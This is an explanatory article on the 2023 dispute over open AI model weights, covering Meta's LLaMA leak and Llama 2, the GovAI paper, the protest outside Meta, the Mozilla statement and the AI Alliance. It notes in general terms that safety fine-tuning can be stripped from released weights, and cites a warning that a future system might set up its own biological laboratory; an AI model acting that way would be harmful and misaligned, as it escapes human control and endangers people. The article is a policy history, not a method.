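# The 2023 campaigns over open AI model weights: the protest at Meta, the Mozilla statement and the AI Alliance

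## Why Meta's model releases were disputed in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, two sides campaigned over whether AI companies should let anyone download their most capable models. Holly Elmore, an American campaigner for a pause in AI development, led a small protest against the practice outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, hosted a statement in favour of openness in October, and in December Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition to support it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was at the centre of the dispute because earlier that year it had let approved researchers, and then almost anyone who accepted its licence, download its language models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models on their own servers.

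### What a download gives away

A language model consists mostly of numbers. During training, a program uses an enormous amount of text to adjust these numbers repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) define these numbers, called model weights, as the values that determine how an input becomes an output. Running the model also requires its architecture (the code that sets out how the numbers fit together) and inference code, which outside developers can easily write.

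Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, which is nearly all of the cost. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, released in July 2023. The finished model takes up about 129 gigabytes and could run on two graphics processors, rented for roughly $4 an hour in total.

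A developer can sell or lend the use of a model without parting with the file. It keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests through an API (application programming interface), so that users see only the answers. If it publishes the weights for anyone to take, the model has open weights, whether or not the training data and code come with them. Control then sits in quite different places:

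| Who can... | API access | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| filter requests and answers | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, if they want to |
| update the model | The developer, for all users at once | Each holder, who may ignore a new version |
| withdraw the model | The developer | Nobody, once copies are out |
| alter the model | Users, within limits that the developer sets and can monitor | Any holder with the skill and the computing power |

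Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It gives no lasting protection once the weights are released, because anyone who has them can undo it.

One arrangement in between is a gated download, in which the developer sends the weights only to people it has approved. Meta began this way.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (in effect, weights). The company wanted the models to be small enough for researchers without huge computers to study. The technical paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size. In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would release the models under a noncommercial research licence and approve applicants case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent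 misuse".

Meta's approval process kept LLaMA's files restricted for about a week. On 3 March somebody posted a link to them on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and copies spread from there. A Meta spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* admitted that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said the strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements, since the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that some advocates of open research were calmer about the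 leak and expected it to push developers into building safeguards.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They acknowledged that full access allows kinds of testing that closed systems do not, and that a field with only a few dominant companies is bad for competition. But they held that, at that stage of the technology, developers could update and control centralised models better when abuse appeared. They also complained that when asked to write a note posing as someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a base model that nobody had yet tuned to follow instructions or refuse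 requests. But the senators were more or less objecting to Meta's decision to release such a model with few restraints. They asked whether Meta had considered alternatives, such as an API or a restricted environment that it would provide itself.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, free for commercial use as well as research. It published the weights of both a base model and a version tuned for conversation, and this time it did not vet researchers one by one. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. Before the release, its staff and outside testers had tried hostile prompts on the tuned models to find weaknesses, and Meta used the results in further tuning, but it reported no such exercise for the base model.

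Zuckerberg said Meta had open-sourced its models because a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress". Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted this with the view of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who had said in March that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. OpenAI had started as an open-source company but by then sold access to models it did not share, so both men had a stake in the question.

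### The licence and the open-source label

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 was released to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) observed that this threshold seemed to exclude a few of Meta's social media rivals, including Snapchat. Licensees also agreed not to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) except into models derived from Llama 2. A separate use policy prohibited many activities, including weapons development, malware, disinformation and the operation of critical infrastructure. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the agreement, and the user then had to delete the model.

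Meta called these releases open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, asked it to stop. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that Llama 2's licence did both, the first through its limit on large companies and the second through its use policy. The Initiative was glad that Meta had lowered barriers and did not question its wish to hold off competitors. But it worried that a developer cannot know in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable, and it pointed out that work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure might do a lot of good. About a year later, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* made the same complaint about the Llama 3 models.

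People worried about misuse had another reason to discount the licence. Seger and colleagues noted that breaches are hard to track once the weights are public, and that a contract will not deter somebody planning serious harm. They used "open source" for any model that the public could download free of charge, and much of the 2023 argument used the term just as loosely. Some critics therefore thought Meta's restrictions went too far, while others thought they would not restrain the people planning serious harm.

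### Meta's case for release

The dispute came amid wider alarm about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and, among many other measures, for ways to track leaked models. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that leaders from Meta had not signed, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted the absence of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

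LeCun gave Meta's reasons to the Senate intelligence committee on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) named safety and access as the two issues that would define the coming years, and argued that openness helped with both. Outside researchers and developers could test a published model, find its weaknesses and fix them in the open, while businesses and academics would get tools that they could not afford to build. He also made the economic argument that AI would progress faster and more securely if the industry built on one open model as its standard, much as it had with the internet of 1992, instead of dozens of companies each building their own.

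This position rested on a low estimate of the danger. LeCun told the senators that even the most powerful systems of the day were far from human intelligence, and that a child could learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while no domestic robot could. If the models were that limited, the expected harms were familiar ones, such as phishing and misinformation, which he compared to the misuse of earlier technologies.

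LeCun's argument about foreign rivals is weaker. He said that by open-sourcing its current tools, the United States could improve its models faster than adversaries could get the tools and build on them. He offered no evidence for this, and a rival can download a published file on the same day as everyone else. For the claim to hold, the American lead would have to come from something other than the weights, perhaps talent or computing power, and he did not explain that.

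He also conceded that not every model could or should be open-sourced and that proprietary models had a role, a point that accounts of the dispute often omit. His testimony gave no test for deciding which models should be open and which should be proprietary.

### The case for caution

The GovAI paper, from the same month, is largely an attempt to supply one. Its claim is narrower than the campaigning around it might suggest. Seger and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, and said in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky. They argued that some highly capable models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, because they could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. For timing they relied partly on Anthropic, a company that did not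 release its own weights, which had forecast in July 2023 that models might give real help to people misusing biology within two to three years.

Seger and colleagues' main argument concerns whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it usually helps defenders, because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, a patch tends to fix it completely, and automatic updates carry the patch to most users. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, they doubted that any of this applies to AI. Researchers understand too little of how large models work to repair them cleanly, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A software patch also improves the product for the user, while a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before, so the people most likely to cause harm have the most reason to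 keep the old copy. This seems to be the strongest reply to LeCun, whose case for safety depends on fixes reaching the models people run. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and said the balance would vary from model to model.

They then asked how far developers could get the benefits of openness by other means:

- Staged release: the developer offers successively larger versions through an API and watches how people use and misuse each one. If it keeps having to add safeguards along the way, that is a sign that full release would go badly.
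- Outside audits and red-teaming, in which approved testers probe a model before release, plus bounties for members of the public who report safety failures. An early OpenAI trial drew more than 1,500 submissions but turned up little that its own testers had missed.
- Research APIs, which would let trusted researchers modify a model more freely than ordinary customers can, without taking the weights away.
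- Gated download for vetted recipients, with a record of who they are and, where feasible, a distinct fingerprint in each copy.

Meta had tried a version of the last of these in February, and the files leaked within about a week. The paper cited the leak as a reason to expect more. Vetting and fingerprints might deter a leaker or help identify one, but they would not recover the leaked weights.

The other options also have drawbacks, which the paper acknowledges. Staged release delays the benefits and may let less careful competitors take the market. A company that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones, and it can limit what researchers find out by controlling their access, so the authors suggested that an independent body might allocate access. Research into a model's internal workings needs nearly complete access, which the APIs of 2023 did not give. The authors also thought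 that openness most benefited people adapting existing models to new uses, for whom plugins and gated access were only partial substitutes.

They were less convinced that releasing models would reduce the concentration of power. Few groups outside the large companies could afford to train a leading model, even with Meta's files, and Meta could build outsiders' improvements into its own products. To give the public a say, they preferred citizens' assemblies, changes to how AI companies govern themselves, and regulation.

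They therefore recommended that developers assess the risks before any release, including how others could modify the model afterwards, and that governments be ready to enforce this through liability, licensing or fines where the risks were high enough. They acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, and that regulators might come to serve the industry. They still thought intervention was necessary because a mistaken release could not be reversed.

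## The protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, September 2023

The GovAI researchers wanted developers to assess each model before deciding whether to release it, but Holly Elmore wanted Meta to stop releasing weights altogether. On 19 September, the day LeCun testified to the Senate, she invited people to join her in a protest outside the company's San Francisco office.

Elmore had a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked on wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She had heard the arguments about AI risk for about ten years through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she began working on AI only after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. People in AI safety had long assumed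 that the public would find their worries crazy, but polls that spring suggested otherwise. She thought public campaigning was the obvious next step, but others were less keen, so she did it herself.

### The call and the turnout

The call went up on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, asked people to come to 250 Howard Street at 4 pm on Friday 29 September, and made three demands of Meta:

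- stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights
- take AI risks seriously
- take responsibility for the harms its AIs cause

Outsiders could check compliance only with the demand about weights. Elmore chose the hour so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home. When one forum user asked whether any AI researchers worked in that building, she replied but did not say. Another user, Steven Byrnes, recalled that when protesters once gathered outside his former employer, managers suggested that staff leave by a side door.

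Elmore said 25 people came, correcting an interviewer who had guessed ten. DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". At least two people who announced on the forum that they would come had reservations. Matthew Barnett was vaguely against trying to stop AI development at that point and did not think the Llama models were dangerous yet. But he wanted to challenge the idea that a developer makes a model safe by making its original weights safe. Linch, who worked in grantmaking, was unsure whether the protest would do any good and went partly to counteract a possible bias, since some of Linch's funding probably came indirectly from Meta.

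PauseAI, the international campaign group that Joep Meindertsma had founded in Utrecht that May, did not formally organise the protest. It marks the date "not officially PauseAI" on its list of past protests, which has no other entry for September 2023. Another group, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), wrote in its newsletter of a protest at Meta's headquarters, which are in Menlo Park, but it gave the same date and organiser and was almost certainly describing the gathering on Howard Street. There is no record of a second protest at Meta that month.

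### The irreversible proliferation argument

The press release, which survives in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), sets out the reasoning more fully than the call did. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can recall published weights. This was as true of Llama 2 as it would be of any later model.
2. Safeguards do not survive release. This also concerned Llama 2, whose base version had no safety fine-tuning to begin with.
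3. Later models will be able to do more harm. Researchers had found that language models could scale up phishing, suggest cyberattacks, and help with dangerous chemicals or the planning of biological attacks. The protesters expected such abilities to grow, and thought them more worrying as developers built agents that act without a person in the loop. This is a forecast about future models, and the findings behind it were about language models in general.
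4. Meta had said it would keep releasing weights, so it had to change the policy now, before one of the dangerous models was out.

Elmore compared AI to medicines and aircraft, which regulators expect to be safe before anyone sells them. She summarized LeCun's position as a "Wild West" in which good AIs fight bad ones, and objected to it. She said LeCun was not worried about bad actors getting hold of even superhuman AI. She did not mention that he had told the Senate ten days earlier that some models should stay closed.

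The release also quoted Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and director of StakeOut.AI. He said people were already misusing openly released models to make non-consensual pornography and hateful content, and that Llama 2 and its successors would probably make fraud and propaganda much easier.

It is hard to dispute that released weights cannot be recalled, and this explains the protesters' urgency, since a company that waits for proof of harm will get it too late to act. But it does not show that Meta had to stop before its next model rather than, say, three models later. Someone could accept every factual claim in the press release and still prefer GovAI's approach of testing each model before release. To justify a complete stop, one must also doubt that the tests would catch the danger or that Meta would act on the results. Elmore argued something close to this in her interview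 with The Inside View, though about AI development as a whole. She said that nobody knows where the cliff is, so a plan to brake just before it is no plan. Her case against Meta is weaker because it leaves out this step.

### Objections on the forums

Most of the recorded criticism came from people who were worried about AI, or at least spent time on forums where many others were. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to the call the next day, and his comment eventually scored slightly higher than the call.

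Ngo objected mainly to the opening sentence, which called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe". He thought this was untrue of the models then available, and expected the Llama releases so far to do considerably more good than harm. He wanted Elmore to say plainly that she was protesting against a policy because of what future models might do. Many people already dismissed AI risk on the grounds that current models were harmless, and he feared that in five or ten years anyone proposing serious safety policy would have to answer for many earlier warnings that had proved false.

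Elmore answered that the models were unsafe in both senses, now because of what people could use them for and later because of what they could do themselves. Ngo thought this was the problem, because one word was covering two claims of very different size. Others defended Elmore. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, said most of the public would not notice the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy, and that precision matters more when someone is drafting a law. The user simeon_c doubted that any social movement had ever been well calibrated, and guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement succeed. Another user, orthonormal, sided with Ngo for a different reason, arguing that a campaign about moderate harms might win rules that deal with those harms but do not reduce the risk of extinction.

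Ngo seems to have been right about the wording. Johnston may well be right about passers-by, but Elmore's argument did not depend on Llama 2 already being dangerous, so the claim was easy for critics to attack and gained her little.

Elmore received a smaller correction on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk and where she had posted the same call. She had written that because Meta had published the weights, anyone could remove the safety measures. A commenter pointed out that Meta had also released base models, which had no safety measures to remove. Elmore had not realised this and promised to adjust her wording where she could. The correction arguably helped her case, since releasing a model with no safeguards is hardly better than releasing one whose safeguards can be removed. A third person thought the tuned models might still be more dangerous because they are easier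 to direct towards a particular goal.

The call originally also accused Meta of free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community with models that were not really open source. Ngo called this the exact opposite of Elmore's other objections, because the policy she wanted was much further from open source than Meta's. Elmore said she was trying to show that open source's good reputation should not extend to model weights, and that Meta's restrictive terms undercut its claim to be simply sharing tools. Ben West argued by analogy that if Meta falsely claimed to be curing cancer, people could fairly object to the goodwill it earned, even if its work was more likely to cure cancer than the alternative.

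Byrnes replied by considering what would happen if Meta gave in. If a company accused of not curing cancer promised to start, everyone would think that a sensible response. But if Meta answered the open-source complaint by making its models fully open, the protesters would have to return the following week and say that things were now worse. West found this persuasive. Elmore deleted the line on 27 September, two days before the protest, and said the point was perhaps too subtle for one. The beliefs that Meta misused a label and that it should not release weights at all are consistent, but together they make a poor protest message.

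Several people asked why Elmore had picked Meta. One EA Forum user wrote that the other three leading AI companies talked about safety while racing to build vastly more powerful systems, whereas Meta dismissed safety but lagged behind. Commenters on LessWrong added that open models gave safety researchers something better to experiment on and might take income away from OpenAI and Google. One of them also saw drawbacks, since open models help people trying to make AI more capable, and outside programmers might find faster ways to train and run them. Elmore called these good points but thought it mattered more that Meta would apply the same policy to stronger models.

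She more or less conceded that the harm from the existing releases might be small. But a trailing company's open model can still add to the danger if it is nearly as good as the leading models and does not refuse the requests they refuse. How much it adds depends on what it can do. No one in the thread answered Gerald Monroe's good question about whether a model that had never trained on data from real laboratories could help a bioterrorist any more than a search engine could.

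The remaining dispute was over whether protest was a useful tactic. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* argued that protest helps when nearly everyone agrees with you but nobody is paying attention, and mostly annoys people when many of them disagree. The commenter thought many people disagreed about AI danger, and that Meta was an especially bad target because giving something away looks virtuous and the protest would make companies with more advanced models look good by comparison.

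Elmore replied that the issue was controversial only on LessWrong and in the technology industry. To show that the public wanted to slow AI down, she cited a poll by an institute that advocated AI regulation. This only partly answers the objection, because the poll was about AI in general and she said in the same reply that the public did not understand the risks of sharing weights. People may come to agree with her once they understand those risks, but she could not yet count them as supporters.

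### Press coverage and Meta's silence

The protest got more attention than a gathering of 25 people usually would. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported on it the following week, and beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* reproduces the opening of that article. The article set the protesters' fears against the view that only an open approach can earn trust. It also said that Meta had released Llama 2's weights without restrictions, overlooking those in the licence. DailyAI compared Meta's releases to throwing a live grenade and quoted Elmore as saying that the policy would become more dangerous as models became more powerful. But it ended by doubting that leaving the technology to a select few would be any better.

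Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to the protest. The closest thing to a response came in March, after the first LLaMA leaked, when the company told Reuters, in a story by Nellis, that it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers. By September it had gone well beyond that by releasing Llama 2.

### From weights to a general pause

Three weeks later Elmore organised the San Francisco part of an international protest. The announcement, *TOMORROW*, promised events in seven places across six countries on 21 October, aimed at the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The protesters asked politicians to ban companies from building superintelligence, asked companies to say they supported a pause in principle, and asked the summit's guests to put safety before economic growth. *TOMORROW* again raised the worry about proliferation, this time arguing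 that rules should apply before training starts because a capability is very hard to contain once it exists.

One participant estimated that 30 to 40 people came to the protest in San Francisco, more than had gone to the one at Meta. The participant guessed that two or three thousand passers-by noticed them over two hours, and that a quarter of the groups passing took a flyer. But the participant already knew about 80% of the protesters from the local AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities, and saw no sign yet of an independent protest movement.

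Elmore still thought the Meta protest had been more successful, judging mainly by press interest. In September, so many journalists were interested that she could barely keep up. In October she was ready for them, but fewer came, though pictures of protesters in orange shirts did a little better online. She told The Inside View that she had not worked out what interests the media. One guess was that the protest outside Meta's office had a more obvious opponent than the one in a San Francisco park, which objected to a summit in another country. Another was that many reporters had their own grievances against Meta and wanted her opinion on them.

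She also thought novelty had helped, describing the September event as the first AI safety protest in the United States, or at least the first at Meta. The broader claim is wrong, since PauseAI lists earlier protests at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and at the United Nations building in New York on 3 June.

She estimated that each protest cost about $2,000, excluding her own salary. The participant who had counted the crowd objected that this left out most of the cost, which was the protesters' time. Many of them had time worth at least $100 an hour, he or she argued, so the October total was $10,000 or more. Others replied that few people would have spent that Saturday earning money, and one would have paid to be there. Both figures are rough, but even the higher one is modest for a campaign that got its argument into the press.

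Despite that result, she decided that her next several events would be about a pause in AI development rather than about weights. In the LessWrong discussion of the Meta protest, she had already written that explaining irreversible proliferation was harder than she had expected, even with knowledgeable people. To see the problem, a listener has to know what weights are, why tuning can be undone and why the analogy with open-source software might fail. A pause needs much less explanation, and people can support it for different reasons, such as fear of extinction or of losing their jobs.

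By the time of the interview, she regretted running what she called "bespoke" protests, each with its own news story and a lot of documentation. She wanted events that people could join without a briefing. She had learned from Howard Street to protest where the opponent was obvious, and she planned her next protest, in February 2024, at OpenAI's office. The occasion was the company's work with the Pentagon, but she said her real reason for choosing OpenAI was that it led the field.

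She wanted an indefinite, worldwide pause on any training that used significantly more resources than existing models had. She set up PauseAI US to campaign for it, and the group registered as a California nonprofit on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) also describes it as separate from Meindertsma's organisation.

Until then Elmore had worked as an individual. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she recalled that she had been able to leave her job because of a grant made to her personally and gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction. Foundations generally want to give to a charity, so she arranged for Manifund, an existing charity, to sponsor the new organisation while it applied for charitable status. She ruled out disruptive tactics for PauseAI US. She thought that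 stunts could work and that some other group might try them, but that an organisation so early in the field had to be beyond reproach.

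## The Mozilla statement and the AI Alliance, October to December 2023

A month after the protest on Howard Street, supporters of openness published their own petition, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has under 400 words and a long list of signatures. The statement is undated but probably came out on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The newsletter Techpresso (2023) reported it on 2 November, and on 7 November Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation and a co-author wrote in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) that they had signed it the week before.

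### The week of the summit

Several governments were then deciding what to do about open models. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, which acknowledged that publishing the weights of powerful models could substantially benefit innovation but also create security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". The order left the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who had until July to recommend a policy (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). European negotiators were still arguing over whether to exempt some open-source components from the EU's AI Act. At the summit, Surman and his co-author noticed some interest in requiring developers to get an official license for large language models.

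Meta's executives were campaigning against early regulation. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had compared fears about AI to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle. In a post on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, or getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He added that scientists who warned of catastrophe were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. If they succeeded, he expected a few companies on the American West Coast and in China to control AI.

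Hassabis denied this two days later. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he divided the risks into near-term harms (such as deepfakes), misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling very advanced systems. He called misuse a question of proliferation and access, which is close to what the protesters had said outside Meta. He also wanted discussion of rules to start well before dangerous systems arrived.

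LeCun had a point about who can afford regulation, since a licence costs a small developer proportionally more than it costs Google. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same worry in July 2026, when the heads of the leading companies were proposing certification for new models. But LeCun's employer, Meta, also stood to gain from the absence of rules. More importantly, a rule can be a good idea even if a company profits from it. LeCun's accusation was about his rivals' motives, and it does not settle whether the misuse they described was likely.

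The statement came out of this argument among companies and governments, and nothing shows that it was a response to the protest. The statement and *A Third Way on AI* mention neither Elmore nor Meta's critics in general. When Surman and his co-author complained that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose approaches that would shut down open-source AI, they linked to press coverage that included Altman's testimony to Congress in May.

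### The argument of the statement

The signatories began by conceding that malicious people can abuse open models and that developers without the right skills can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. This is correct, but it does not compare the risks, and only the developer of a closed model can cut off an abuser. *A Third Way on AI*, which Surman co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused", but gives no figures. Even if the claim were right, it would also matter how long abuse can continue after someone notices it.

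The argument depends mostly on the signatories' next claim, that people had seen "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They must have had open-source software in mind, where outsiders have long found flaws that the original programmers missed. Mozilla gave one example from AI, the discovery of critical bugs in tools that developers use to build and run models. These bugs, known as ShellTorch, could let attackers run their own code on AI servers.

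That is a good example of what open source does well, but the flaws were in ordinary software around the models, not in their weights. Somebody could write a patch, and the people running the servers had good reason to install it.

How far the software record applies to weights seems to depend on whom a flaw hurts. If a published model gives biased answers about job applicants, a company using it to sort applications may face complaints, so it wants to hear about the fault and will probably switch to a corrected version. Outside scrutiny then works much as it does for software. If the fault is instead that the model will help write malware, the GovAI researchers' doubt about patches applies, as does the protesters' argument about irreversible proliferation. Mozilla's two texts address neither point.

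Scrutiny of a dangerous model can still do some good after its release. Researchers may learn how the model became dangerous, developers can use this when they train the next one, and the likely victims can prepare. But scrutiny doesn't change the copies already in circulation, so the analogy with software is reasonable only for a model whose worst use society can tolerate. The signatories gave no way of telling which models those are. AI News observed that companies were still drawing the analogy in a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, without citing any data on flaws found in AI systems.

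The signatories then called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety. Few serious opponents held quite this view, and one can reject it while still wanting a particular model's weights kept private. The GovAI researchers, for instance, had proposed outside audits and research access alongside closed weights, and they doubted that companies would regulate themselves properly.

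The signatories warned that rushing into "the wrong kind" of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. It is hard to disagree with a warning about only the wrong kind, and they gave no example of a bad rule. *A Third Way on AI* objected specifically to licensing. It quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, who thought licensing would increase concentration and might make the risks worse. Narayanan had also signed the statement.

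But Surman and his co-author did support some regulation. They liked much of Biden's order, wanted a comprehensive American privacy law, and complained that the summit had relied too much on companies regulating themselves. They asked governments to enforce competition law and to act before large companies bought up or shut down their rivals, pointing out that Google and Amazon had already invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. They also conceded that open source could be misused to consolidate power "if it's not done right". They did not say whether this applied to Meta, whose licence excluded its largest competitors.

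The statement ended its case with three things that openness should support. They differ a good deal in how much they require anyone to publish weights:

- Independent research into what models can do and what harm they cause. Only part of this needs the weights, since researchers can test how often a model gives dangerous answers through an API if the developer permits it.
- Public scrutiny, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems. A regulator could demand access to a closed model, and arguably needs it more there, since nobody else can look.
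- Lower barriers for new companies that want to build AI responsibly. This is the best argument of the three for open weights, though a small company that adapts a published model remains dependent on whoever publishes the next one.

### Who signed it

A copy of the page from December 2025 names 82 people and gives a total of 1,821 signatures. More than 1,500 people had signed by 7 November 2023, so the statement gained at most about 320 signatures over the following two years.

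The 82 signatories were an unusually mixed group. LeCun signed, as did Joelle Pineau, another senior researcher at Meta. Three people from Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights, also signed, along with one from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Eight signatories gave an affiliation with Mozilla, which had its own stake through Mozilla.ai, a company it had set up to work on open models. None gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft or IBM.

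Some other signatories had spent years criticising large technology companies. Amba Kak ran the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had shown that commercial facial analysis worked badly on darker-skinned women. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier. Stefano Maffulli signed as head of the Open Source Initiative, months after it had asked Meta to stop calling Llama 2 open source. Two serving ministers also signed, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

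The signatories did not necessarily support Meta's policy. They said they held different views, "including different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", which was largely the question the protesters had raised. They did not ask any company to publish a model, or say whether a developer should test a model first, who should judge the results, or whether some models are too dangerous to release. A signatory could support everything in the text and still want OpenAI to keep its weights private while opening its data and test results to researchers. Someone who agreed with GovAI could also have agreed with most of the text.

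This vagueness probably explains the size of the coalition. Kak and LeCun could both oppose control of AI by three or four companies without agreeing on what Meta should do with its next model. The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people distrusted proprietary control as a safety policy, but weak evidence about the release of weights.

Mozilla also described the statement in milder terms than the statement itself used. The statement closes by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". A week later, Surman and his co-author said it acknowledged that open source and open science were "neither a silver bullet nor a danger". That description is more cautious about the benefits but less frank about the risks, which the statement concedes in its opening. They wanted governments and developers to explore "responsible release" but did not explain what made a release responsible.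 Mozilla (2024) took a clearer position the following March, in a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about restricting open models.

### The AI Alliance and its members' interests

On 5 December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition with staff and projects, which the Mozilla signatories never had. It announced more than 50 founding members and collaborators, and *Champion for Openness* counted 57. They included Intel, AMD, Dell, Oracle and Sony, the AI start-ups Hugging Face and Stability AI, the European physics laboratory CERN, NASA, and universities such as Yale and the University of Tokyo. Mozilla and Mistral were not among them.

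The companies missing from the AI Alliance attracted as much comment as its members. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon as absent. Together they made most of the leading models and the chips that ran them. Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, complained to Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that a very small number of institutions had dominated the discussion of AI, and when asked which ones, he replied, "You know who."

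The members planned to develop safety benchmarks and a catalogue of tested tools, support open models in many languages and for science, improve the software that runs AI on different makes of chip, train people, and inform policymakers. None of these plans required members to release anything. In the announcement, Clegg said that the shared tools would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". The Alliance was therefore about as non-committal as the Mozilla statement about which weights to publish, although Meta's leading role made the Alliance's sympathy for open release clear enough.

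Several members of the AI Alliance had commercial motives. A few days before the launch, Meta's executives said they planned to keep their models free and profit from products and services built on them. LeCun said there was "really no commercial downside" to sharing, according to Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology*, which excerpted a Bloomberg report. AMD and Intel competed with Nvidia in selling chips, and would gain if developers used open software that ran equally well on all three companies' chips. IBM had backed the open-source operating system Linux since the 1990s and owned Red Hat, which sells services for it.

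Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, returned the accusation. He told O'Brien that raising fears about open-source innovation was a classic attempt at regulatory capture, and that Microsoft had done the same for decades to protect Windows and Office. He may well be right about Microsoft's past, but his reply has the same weakness as LeCun's post. OpenAI's Sutskever had admitted in April that there were near-term commercial reasons not to open-source a model, but he also gave a separate reason, that a future system might be able to set up its own biological laboratory. Padilla's point about Microsoft does not address that second reason.

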